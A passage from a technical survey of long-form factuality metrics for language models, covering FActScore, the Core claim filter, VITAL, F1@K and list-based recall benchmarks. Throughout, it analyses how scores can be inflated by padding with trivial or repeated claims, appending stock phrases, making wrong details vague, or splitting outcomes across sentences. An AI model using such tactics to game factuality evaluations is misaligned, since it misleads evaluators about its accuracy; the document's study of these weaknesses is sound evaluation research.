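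This is better evidence about ordinary use than the made-to-order texts, because the methods were designed to produce accurate text rather than empty text. The effect is much smaller than the 29 points Mistral gained from uninformative biographies. One method, FAITH, produced filler in only one biography, but it isn't clearly a method to copy. On the general prompts, its precision was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when they were excluded, which implies that about 87% of its answers contained no claims.

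### Stock phrases in summaries

Some factuality scores can be inflated even though they don't count claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses". They then appended "the document discusses" to other summaries. In a separate test, they appended a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

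Neither addition contains any facts from the source, but they raised scores on four of the metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain comparable to that from correcting real errors. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, the score for a sentence about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

Stock phrases raise scores because a trained scoring model has learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries, while padding raises FActScore because the formula gives trivial claims full credit. In another test, which is closer to padding, they appended random sentences from the source to summaries that contained errors. Most of the metrics rose at least as much as they did when the errors were fixed.

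Ramprasad and Wallace argue that metrics should handle even such odd inputs, because they are supposed to work for any pair of document and summary. The most robust metric was asking GPT-4o-mini directly to rate the summary. Its ratings barely changed in response to the stock phrases and did change in response to corrections. But it relied on its own knowledge. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

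## Scoring only distinct and informative claims

Padding raises the score because the formula counts every claim the extractor produces. Core, a filter built by Jiang and colleagues, discards claims that repeat others or that would be true of almost anyone, and it does this before any claims are checked. The score is then the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports. Because Core only changes the list of claims, researchers can add it to FActScore, SAFE or any similar tool.

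Core keeps four of the nine claims extracted from two repetitive sentences about Adil Rami: that he is a professional, a football player, a center-forward and a member of a football squad. The center-forward claim is the only false one of the nine, so dropping five true claims lowers the score from 8/9 to 3/4.

### Choosing which claims to keep

Core pools the claims from all sentences and computes three things:

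- whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since extractors sometimes produce claims that the text didn't make
- whether any claim in the list entails any other
- a weight for each claim, which is higher the more the claim tells the reader

A small language model trained to recognize entailment handles the first two. Comparing each of the 80 claims about North Sentinel Island with every other takes 80 × 79 = 6,320 tests, but Jiang and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the tests can run in parallel.

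Core then solves an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables can only be whole numbers. For each claim i, the variable xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. The program is

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i

Σ (t − aᵢ)xᵢ ≤ 0

where wᵢ is the claim's weight, aᵢ is 1 if the source sentence entails the claim and 0 otherwise, and t is a setting between 0 and 1.

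The first line selects the set of claims with the largest total weight. The next condition prevents Core from keeping two claims if one entails the other, since both variables would be 1 and their sum would be 2. Paraphrases entail each other, so Core keeps at most one of them.

The last condition requires that at least a share t of the kept claims be faithful to the text. This means Σaᵢxᵢ / Σxᵢ ≥ t, and multiplying out gives the form above. If t is 0.8, each faithful claim adds −0.2 to the sum and each unfaithful one adds 0.8, so the set must contain at least four faithful claims for every unfaithful one.

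If every claim had the same weight, Core would simply keep as many claims as possible. That would be a problem for chains of increasingly specific claims, like the one about Michael Collins, because Core can keep only one claim from each chain. It could just as well keep "Michael Collins was a pilot" as the claim that he was Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

### Measuring how much a claim tells the reader

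To set the weights, Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of "bleached" claims, which are likely to be true of any subject of the same kind. For biographies there are nine: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody and is a star. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where P(c | H) is the probability of the claim given the bleached claims H. A claim that is certain has weight 0. With natural logarithms, a claim with probability 0.5 has weight 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has weight 4.61.

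Jiang and colleagues trained a language model to estimate how probable one sentence is given another. Counting how often a claim appears in ordinary text wouldn't give usable probabilities, because people rarely write that someone breathes, so that claim would look informative. Since such models work best on short inputs, they compare each claim with the bleached claims one at a time and use the lowest resulting weight.

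The estimates are imperfect, and Core would keep a trivial claim with even a tiny positive weight if it conflicted with no other claim. To prevent this, a second model checks whether any bleached claim entails the claim, and if one does, Core caps the claim's weight at zero. Core then subtracts a small number, ε, from every weight. This puts the capped claims slightly below zero, so keeping one would reduce the total.

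The published formula for the cap is min(w(c), −log(1 − I)) − ε, where I is 1 if a bleached claim entails c and 0 if not. This seems to be a misprint. When I is 1, −log(0) is infinite and the cap has no effect. Every other claim is capped at zero, so Core would discard the informative claims. Replacing 1 − I with I gives the behavior that the paper describes, and the experiments presumably used that version.

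Core's weight differs from some other measures called informativeness. *Factuality on Demand* (2026), a paper on training models to meet a requested level of accuracy, measures informativeness by counting all the claims in an answer, correct or not. By that measure, an answer that states one claim in ten different ways is ten times as informative as an answer that states it once.

### A six-claim example

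Suppose a text about a chemist named Reis yields six claims, all faithful to the text. Two are paraphrases of the first, and one is trivial. The claim that Reis was born in Lisbon is false, because Reis was born in Braga. The probabilities are made up, and ε is 0.01.

| Claim | Supported | Probability | Final weight | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reis is a chemist | Yes | 0.02 | 3.90 | Yes |
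| 2. Reis works as a chemist | Yes | 0.03 | 3.50 | No |
| 3. Reis's profession is chemistry | Yes | 0.04 | 3.21 | No |
| 4. Reis is known to somebody | Yes | 0.97 | −0.01 | No |
| 5. Reis was born in Lisbon | No | 0.01 | 4.60 | Yes |
| 6. Reis taught in Porto | Yes | 0.005 | 5.29 | Yes |

Claims 1, 2 and 3 entail one another, so Core keeps only claim 1, which has the largest weight of the three. A bleached claim entails claim 4, so Core caps claim 4's weight at zero, and the weight then falls to −0.01. Claims 5 and 6 don't conflict with any other claim. The set with the highest total weight is claims 1, 5 and 6, at 13.79.

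Plain precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and precision with Core is 2/3, or 0.67. Adding ten more paraphrases and trivial claims would raise plain precision to 15/16, or 0.94, but wouldn't change the score with Core.

### When a claim competes with its parts

Extractors often list a compound claim along with its parts. The compound claim entails each part, so Core must keep either the whole or the parts. It keeps the whole if that has the larger weight, which for a claim c₁ with parts c₂ and c₃ means

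P(c₁ | H) < P(c₂ | H) × P(c₃ | H)

Core keeps the compound claim when its parts are less likely to be true together than if they were independent.

Jiang and colleagues use this to explain how Core handles someone who lists every possible outcome. Suppose the claims are that a coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands both heads and tails. The two single-outcome claims each have a probability of 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The compound claim is impossible, so its probability is close to zero and its weight is higher than that of the other two combined. Core keeps only the compound claim, which is false, so the score is 0. Under plain scoring, naming both outcomes would score 50%.

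This works only if the extractor produces the compound claim. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" contradict each other, but neither entails the other, and the program has no rule against contradictions. If those are the only two claims extracted, Core keeps both and the score is still 50%. A model could probably cause this by putting the outcomes in separate sentences, because FActScore extracts claims one sentence at a time.

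The same rule strengthens the incentive to leave out details that might be wrong. Suppose a text gives the wrong year for Collins's flight, and the extractor produces a chain of four claims, of which only the most specific includes the year. Plain precision is 3/4, but Core keeps only the most specific claim, so its score is 0/1. If the text leaves out the year, it scores 1 on both measures. Core also gives full credit to a vague claim, such as that someone was born in the 1970s, because no bleached claim entails it.

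### Scores with the filter

Jiang and colleagues applied Core to the same ordinary and padded texts that they had scored without it. These are the scores with Core:

| Topic and scoring method | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.68% | 5.35% |
| Biographies, finer extraction | 48.3% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 2.16% | 7.32% |
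| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.35% | 4.37% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 3.41% | 1.00% |
| Geography, FActScore | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 1.68% | 1.22% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 71.3% | 4.23% | 1.76% | 0.0% | 0.07% |

With Core, padded text no longer outscores ordinary text in any row of the table. On biographies, Mistral's uninformative text scored 29 points above its ordinary text under plain FActScore, but 13 points below it with Core. The margin is smaller with finer extraction, at less than 5 points. In the extra test on geography with VeriScore's extraction, ordinary text scored 76.9% with Core, uninformative text 5.1% and repetitive text 12.7%.

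GPT-2's near-zero scores suggest that a text scores zero when Core discards all of its claims. If so, the score also measures whether a text contains anything worth checking, which is useful but isn't precision in the usual sense.

The results for repetitive text are harder to explain. If a text consists of one fact in 20 wordings, keeping one wording at random shouldn't change its expected score. Removing duplicates alone would have left the score for Mistral's repetitive biographies near 78%, but it fell to 21.9%. This is possibly because Core keeps the wording with the highest weight, which may add a detail the evidence doesn't support. The training examples include "Emmett Skilton's birth certificate says New Zealand" and "Kalki Koechlin represents Indian culture". The entailment model may also have treated some odd paraphrases as separate facts, or the filter may have emptied some texts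 completely.

The test with corrupted biographies gives clearer evidence, because Jiang and colleagues knew they had inserted false claims. With Core, the clean biographies scored 49.6% and the corrupted ones 41.0%. Adding ten uninformative sentences raised the corrupted score to only 42.2%, and adding ten repetitive ones raised it to 43.0%. Without Core, the same additions had raised the corrupted score above the clean score. On culture and entertainment, even 50 uninformative sentences raised the corrupted score from 70.1% to 71.5%, well below the clean score of 79.8%.

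Core usually lowers the scores of ordinary text only slightly. Outside medicine, those scores fell by between 0.4 and 5.6 points, but in medicine they fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. SAFE is probably not the cause of the larger drop, since ordinary biographies scored with SAFE lost only 0.4 points. Medical answers may contain more general advice that is true but uninformative, in which case the lower score is deserved. But bleached claims are also harder to write for questions about many different treatments than for people, and a poor list of them could cause Core to discard useful statements.

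Filtering can also change a single text's score much more than it changes the average. Jiang and colleagues report that precision for the ordinary answer about North Sentinel Island differed by more than 80% before and after filtering. The average for ordinary geography texts moved by 1.6 points.

### What the filter misses

Core uses the weights only to choose which claims to keep, then counts every kept claim equally. Suppose the text about Reis also said that she has had colleagues, and the model gave this a probability of 0.9. No bleached claim entails it, so its final weight is about 0.10 and Core keeps it, which raises the score from 2/3 to 3/4.

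The weights could go into the score as well:

weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

By this formula, the claim about colleagues would leave Reis's score at 0.67. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses a formula of this form, with weights taken from reference answers. Weighting limits how much a nearly empty claim can add, but it doesn't change which claims are worth adding. If A is the weight of the supported claims and B is the total weight, a new claim with weight w and chance q of passing changes the expected score from A/B to (A + qw)/(B + w). The expected score rises exactly when q > A/B, whatever the weight w. A model would therefore still get a higher expected score by leaving out informative claims whose chance of passing is below A/B.

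Core's tests also used padding that closely resembled the list of bleached claims. The attack models learned from handwritten examples such as "Adil Rami has certain abilities", "Somebody knows Emmett Skilton" and "Song Kang has a name". The list includes having some abilities, being known to somebody and being a name. A model trained against Core would learn to write trivial claims that the list doesn't cover. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core isn't guaranteed to stop every kind of padding, and their experiments didn't include an attacker that adapts to the filter.

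Some items on the list, such as "is famous" and "is a star", aren't true of everyone, and many people in the test set are obscure. If a text falsely calls a little-known village teacher famous, Core drops the claim as trivial and the error doesn't lower the text's score.

Entailment is a narrow test of repetition. "Adil Rami is a football player" and "Adil Rami is a member of a football squad" mean almost the same thing, but Core keeps both because neither entails the other. Core compares only two claims at a time, so it can keep a claim that follows from two others combined. The entailment model also makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that scores barely changed with other entailment models (correlations of 0.98 or 0.99), but they tested ordinary text, and padded text contains many more near-duplicates.

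The faithfulness condition can make Core select a trivial claim it would otherwise leave out. Suppose t is 0.7 and the text had said that Reis studied in Porto, so claim 6 was the extractor's mistake. Claims 1, 5 and 6 are no longer allowed together, because only two of the three are faithful. Adding claim 4 raises the faithful share to 3/4. This lowers the total weight by 0.01 but lets Core keep a claim with weight 5.29, so the best set now includes the trivial claim.

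There is little evidence that the claims Core keeps are the ones readers find informative. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested whether scores moved in the right direction, because they consider human judgments of factual precision hard to collect without biasing the annotators. Their annotator rated 40 ordinary texts for repetitiveness and triviality. Repetitiveness averaged 2.80 where Core had removed few claims and 2.85 where it had removed many, while triviality averaged 1.50 and 1.70 respectively. Jiang and colleagues say that removal correlated well with the ratings, but such small differences could easily be due to chance.

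### Merging repeats and keeping partial credit

*TriQua* removes repeated information but still gives partial credit to partly correct statements. It splits each statement into a basic fact and qualifiers such as time or place, and counts each as one unit. For example, the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments, has three units, and if only the year is wrong, two of the three are supported. The score is the number of distinct supported units divided by the total number of distinct units.

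Merging matters because splitting statements this way creates new repeats. *TriQua* gives the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo won the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil while playing for Corinthians. The extractor may produce one fact for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. That makes four units, although the sentence contains only three pieces of information. Counting the repeated unit once brings the total back to three.

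On 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' study, *TriQua*'s scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the language model that ran the procedure. A version that didn't merge repeats agreed less well. However, the human scores are plain precision, which counts repeated and trivial claims in full, so agreement with them can't show that padding doesn't inflate a score. A score that corrected strongly for padding might agree less.

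*TriQua* has no measure of informativeness, so "Ronaldo is a person" would count as a unit like any other. It describes merging only repeated units and has no test for whether differently worded units mean the same thing, so twenty paraphrases of one fact would probably count many times.

### Scoring only the claims that answer the question

A claim can be informative in Core's sense and still be beside the point. When someone asks who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", it is surprising information that the song was the lead single from Whitney Houston's second album, but it doesn't answer the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, weight claims by their importance to the question instead. (In a later paper on recall, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply a similar idea to the facts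 that an answer should contain.)

Their score, VITAL, starts by extracting claims the way FActScore does. A language model then ranks the claims by how much they matter to the question and labels each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". The model is instructed to ignore whether claims are true, so that a wrong answer still counts as vital. The score is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports.

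A normal answer to the question about the song produced 22 claims. Only two were vital: that George Merrill wrote the song and that Shannon Rubicam did. The claims that Whitney Houston is a singer and that the title refers to a song were less important, so neither could affect the score.

To test VITAL, Wanner and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 prompts. They had the model make two altered versions of each answer, one that omitted the most important piece of information and one that falsified it.

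| Type of prompt and score | Normal | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, all claims | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended, vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Single-answer, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |

On questions with a single answer, getting that answer wrong lowered the score by 6 points when all claims counted and by 24 points when only vital claims did. Normal answers scored about 10 points higher over all claims than over vital claims alone, so the surrounding material raised the score although nobody had tried to inflate it. The prompts asked for a whole paragraph even in reply to trivia questions, which encouraged such material.

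Wanner and colleagues also computed precision over only the first few claims of each answer. For falsified answers to single-answer questions, precision was around 60% near the beginning and rose as later claims diluted the error.

VITAL is much less useful for biographies and other open-ended prompts, where the falsified answers lost only 7 points. Wanner and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether someone's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most. On average, the model labeled 11 of 29 claims as vital for open-ended prompts, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions.

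The labels aren't always consistent. In the normal answer about the song, the claim that the duo wrote it specifically for Houston was labeled "okay". In the falsified answer, a nearly identical claim was labeled "vital", and so was the claim that the duo wrote the song, which the first claim already implies. VITAL doesn't remove duplicates, so a model could still raise its score by repeating a vital claim in which it has high confidence.

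Wanner and colleagues also tried counting every claim, with weights that decrease steadily down the ranking. This separated good answers from altered ones less clearly than checking whether any vital claim was wrong, because errors in the top claims lower the score only slightly. For example, if the top claim of 22 gets weight 22 and the last gets weight 1, the top two together have 43/253 of the weight, or 17%, so an answer that gets only those two wrong still scores 83%. The researchers leave open where better weights should come from and suggest that the weights may depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

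The stricter check flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. On single-answer questions, it flagged 90% of the falsified answers, 45% of the normal answers, and only 42% of the answers with the key information removed.

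## Benchmark studies that measure coverage as well as precision

Filtering or weighting an answer's claims can't reveal what the answer leaves out. To measure omissions, a benchmark needs a standard for what a complete answer contains. Researchers have used either a target number of supported claims or a list of specific facts, sometimes weighted.

### A target number of claims

F1@K takes the first approach by setting a target of K supported claims. Song and colleagues set K to the median calculated from the responses of 16 models, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for questions asking for simple explanations and 11 for prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

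When K is the median number of claims, about half of all responses fall below it and can't reach full recall even if every claim in them is true. Some may be complete answers to simple questions. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that using one K for all prompts can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. Jafari and colleagues add that the median depends on the models in the pool. Including a few wordy models can raise K, which lowers every other model's recall.

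Measuring recall as well as precision changes how models rank on LongFact. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 had the highest precision, at 90.8%, but its recall was only 56.3%, and it ranked 13th out of 16 models on F1@K. GPT-4o ranked first on F1@K, with 85.4% precision and 89.8% recall.

That ranking depends on K. At K = 32, GPT-3.5's recall of 56.3% corresponds to about 18 supported claims per answer, and GPT-4o's recall corresponds to about 29 (counting at most 32 from any one answer). If every answer from each model had these average values, both models would have full recall at K = 10, and GPT-3.5 would score higher because it is more precise, with an F1@K of 0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would take the lead once K passed about 19, and at K = 32 it would be ahead by 0.88 to 0.70, fairly close to the published scores of 0.87 and 0.65. Real answers vary in length, so the exact crossing point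 would differ, but a lower K favors the model that writes less.

Researchers use different values of K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, for the same task. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* sets K to 20 for biographies, the median from an earlier pool of responses. A biography with 20 supported claims gets full recall in that study but only 77% with Song and colleagues' K of 26. The choices of K, evidence source and judge each changed the study's results more than any of the five training methods it compared.

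Studies still use a fixed K mainly because the alternatives take a lot of work. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of facts a user wants, and argues that defining the complete set of expected facts is infeasible for open-ended text.

### Reporting the count itself

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer should have. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the published formula caps it at 1. They instead report precision alongside the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level.

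They used these two numbers to compare reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that don't. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

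QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen but at much lower precision, so which is better depends on the reader. DeepSeek R1 did worse than V3 on both measures. (All four models are now old, so the table says little about current reasoning models.)

On LongFact, QwQ averaged 42.8 supported claims and Qwen averaged 33.8. Both averages are above 32, so recall capped at K = 32 would hide much of the difference that the plain count shows. OpenAI published such a count for GPT-5 in 2025 but reported only error rates for GPT-5.6.

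A count exposes short answers, but it also rewards padding. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article. It would score well on precision and detail but be useless. They therefore also had GPT-4o judge which of two models' answers followed the instructions better. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen's 68% of the time, even though QwQ's had lower precision, so this comparison isn't a substitute for checking facts either.

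### Lists of reference facts

A list replaces the question "how many?" with "which ones?" For each prompt, researchers write down the facts that a good answer could contain and compute

R = listed facts that the answer covers / all listed facts

Liu and colleagues built such lists for FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions. Of these, 649 are prompts that people gave to chatbots, and 447 come from Reddit forums such as r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. They removed questions that allow too many answers, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could be complete.

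For the chatbot prompts, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote an answer. Liu and colleagues extracted the claims, checked them against Google Search results and put all the supported ones on the list, about 71 from each answer. For the Reddit questions, they extracted the facts from highly rated human answers, using an average of 2.83 answers per question. Llama 3.3 70B then decided whether a new answer covered each listed fact.

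They also changed how claims are extracted, because an extractor can raise precision by dropping a condition. One answer they examined predicts that the price of gold would fall if people no longer wanted gold jewelry. SAFE left out the condition and extracted only the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more. VeriFact, their extraction method, uses three language models to find such gaps and then repairs the claims. In a sample chosen because it contained many gaps, human repairs changed the verdict on 24.9% of the repaired claims. After the repairs, the evidence supported far fewer of these claims and contradicted many more.

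Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, all prompts | Recall, chatbot prompts | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 52.4% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0% | 49.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.8% | 44.1% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 123B | 82.2% | 46.6% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
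| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 37.3% | 54.3% | 12.7% |

The paper stresses that high precision doesn't always go with high recall. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest precision of the models with downloadable weights, but three others in that group had higher recall. But across all twelve models, the two measures mostly rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. FactRBench is therefore weak evidence that more precise models are generally less complete. Its stronger result is that every model's recall was far below its precision.

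Recall scores depend heavily on who wrote the list. GPT-4o's recall was almost 10 points above Mistral 123B's on the chatbot prompts, where GPT-4o had helped write the lists, but the same as Mistral's on Reddit. Llama 3.1 405B, which also helped write the lists, was slightly ahead of Mistral on the chatbot prompts and almost 3 points behind on Reddit. Liu and colleagues warn that the list writers' scores may be inflated, and the comparison with Reddit suggests that they are inflated enough to change the ranking.

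Liu and colleagues attribute the low Reddit scores to the greater variety of human answers. Several people replying to one question will mention different causes, examples and digressions, and their combined list is longer than any sensible single answer. The low scores therefore don't mean that the answers left out five-sixths of what readers needed.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. It replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official one. This answer repeats the premise and gives no reason, yet its precision was 100%. Its recall was only 33.7%, because the list of reference facts included reasons the answer left out, such as concerns about discrimination. Even 33.7% is high for an answer that explains nothing, probably because the list contained several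 versions of the premise. Liu and colleagues describe compiling the supported facts from all the reference answers but don't mention merging duplicates, so a fact that four models state may count four times.

### Padding against a list

The earlier example of a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, shows why recall measured against a list of facts is harder to inflate with padding than recall based on a count of supported claims. Suppose the list has 30 distinct, nontrivial facts about the person, and the biography covers ten of them. Its other two supported claims are not on the list. The last column gives the harmonic mean of precision and list-based recall.

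| Version of the biography | Precision | F1@K, K = 32 | F1 with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 20 trivial truths added | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Four wrong dates made vague | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Five listed facts added | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Five true but unlisted facts added | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 32 trivial truths and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding twenty trivial but true claims covers none of the listed facts, so recall stays at 10/30. Precision rises, but F1 rises only from 0.43 to 0.47, and it can't exceed 0.50 at this recall however much padding the model adds. Repeating a listed fact doesn't raise recall either, because each fact counts only once.

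Vague claims gain little for a similar reason. In Jafari and colleagues' version, a claim covers a fact only if a careful reader given nothing but the claim would be confident that the fact is true. "Born in the 1970s" doesn't cover "born on 4 May 1974". The vague date still counts as correct for precision, but it doesn't add to recall.

In the table, five true, informative facts that the list omits raise F1 only to 0.45, a smaller gain than 20 trivial truths produce. With a count instead of a list, they would add as much to the score as five listed facts. A list therefore penalizes an answer for including facts that the list's writers didn't know, which matters most for expert or unusual answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that missing facts make their recall scores unreliable. The advantages of a list also depend on it being free of trivia and duplicates, and the question about English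 suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

### When the prompt supplies the list

The problem of incomplete lists disappears if the list is part of the task. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a set of claims and told them to write a text that included all of the claims and no others. The input contains no duplicates or contradictions. If C is the set of input claims and C′ the set of claims extracted from the answer, then

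precision = claims in C′ that match a claim in C / all claims in C′

recall = claims in C that match a claim in C′ / all claims in C

K is the length of the list, so no one has to estimate it. True statements that aren't on the list count as errors, so ordinary padding lowers precision. Rewording a listed claim several times could still raise precision.

He and colleagues tested this on six kinds of text, including biographies and answers to history questions. GPT-4o had the highest average F1 of the existing models, at 90.5%, but only 27.9% of its texts were perfect. The share of perfect texts fell from 47.3% for simple explanations, which averaged 12.5 input claims, to 7.7% for the longest biographies, which averaged 50.5. Much of this fall is expected, because a model that handled each claim correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 50 right in only 36% of texts.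 Mistakes by the extractor or the checker would lower the share further.

The paper describes the texts with an imperfect F1 as hallucinations, but leaving out a claim can also make F1 imperfect. The task supplies every fact to the model, so missing knowledge can't explain an omission.

One of the six tasks paired a famous person's name with facts about someone else, for example asking for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 scored 1.0% on it, mostly because it refused to write false information. Its scores on the other five tasks ranged from 63.8% to 93.1%, but this one brought its average down to 69.4%. A benchmark that measures only coverage of the list counts such a refusal as a failure, even though many people would approve of it.

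Complete coverage also doesn't make a text good. As a check, He and colleagues joined the input claims together without rewriting them. The result was perfect by their measure, but a model that graded how well the text followed the instructions gave it an average of 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for ordinary answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Giving important facts more weight

An unweighted list of facts counts the name of someone's school as much as the reason they are famous. Jafari and colleagues weight the facts to correct this. To build their list, they retrieve documents about the prompt from Wikipedia or Google Search, extract facts and merge near-duplicates. Their extraction prompt tells the model to avoid general statements that would apply to many things, which keeps some padding off the list.

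A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). If these ratings are r and s, the fact's importance is

w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two. Weighted recall is

weighted recall = total importance of covered facts / total importance of all listed facts

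With α = β = 1, a fact rated 5 on both scales has importance 2, and one rated 1 on both has importance 0. Suppose a list has three facts, with importance 2, 0.75 and 0.25, and an answer covers only the last two. Plain recall is 2/3, while weighted recall is 1/3.

They tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection based on web documents. These are the unweighted results for three of the models:

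| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongForm: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

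The precision figures are also suspiciously low. In 2023, human checkers gave ChatGPT a precision of 58% on biographies of the same people, so GPT-4o-mini's 13% is hard to believe. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, and the lists averaged only 11.4 facts per biography. The retrieved passages probably contained too little to check a full answer. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers.

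On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than 2 points higher, and its precision was 10 points lower. A score based on the number of supported claims would have rewarded Gemini much more for its longer answers.

Models covered the lists better when the researchers kept only the one or five most important facts on each. A plain recall score therefore counts as missing some facts that a good short answer might reasonably leave out.

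*MAD-Fact* sets the weights by agreement between models instead of asking for ratings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and a program merges the claims that mean the same thing. A fact that all three models mention has weight 4, one that two mention has weight 3, and one that only one mentions has weight 2. Recall is then

R = total weight of the answer's supported claims / (γ × total weight of the list)

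with a maximum of 1. The setting γ is 1 or 0.8. The lower value allows for the fact that the combined list contains more than a good answer needs.

The tests used 250 LongFact prompts and 250 Chinese questions from LongHalluQA, a new benchmark. The gap between precision and recall was clearest on LongFact, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest precision of nine models (90.8%) but the lowest recall (24.9%) and the lowest F1. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest F1, with 87.7% precision and 44.5% recall. So GPT-3.5 shows high precision and low coverage whether coverage is measured with a count or a weighted list. On the Chinese questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo also had the lowest precision, so low coverage doesn't always accompany high precision.

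Agreement between models is a questionable measure of importance. Any model writing about Adil Rami will mention that he is a footballer, so this fact gets the highest weight although it tells the reader the least. The recall formula is also weak because it adds up the weights of the answer's own claims instead of checking off facts on the list. The paper describes merging duplicates in the reference answers but not in the answer being scored, so five wordings of one fact could earn its weight five times. The paper also doesn't specify the weight of a true claim that isn't on the list. If that weight is above zero, padding can raise recall as it does under F1@K.

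In *MAD-Fact*, two people rated the models' answers to 50 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the weighted F1. The reported p-value of 0.036 is consistent with a correlation over nine points, one for each model. The paper reports no correlation for an unweighted score, so the result doesn't show that the weights improved agreement with human ratings.

### Possible causes of low coverage

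A model can have low recall because it doesn't know the facts, because it knows them but is unsure, or because its developers trained it to be brief. The list of facts used to measure recall may also be longer than any reader would want. A benchmark score is the same in all these cases, so we can't use it to determine whether a model has left out uncertain facts to protect its precision.

Song and colleagues' study tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version averaged 16 sentences per answer, and the November version averaged fewer than 9. On biographies, precision rose from 43.9% to 54.1% between the two versions, while recall fell from 49.2% to 30.6%. A loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large drop in recall, most of which probably came from the shorter answers.

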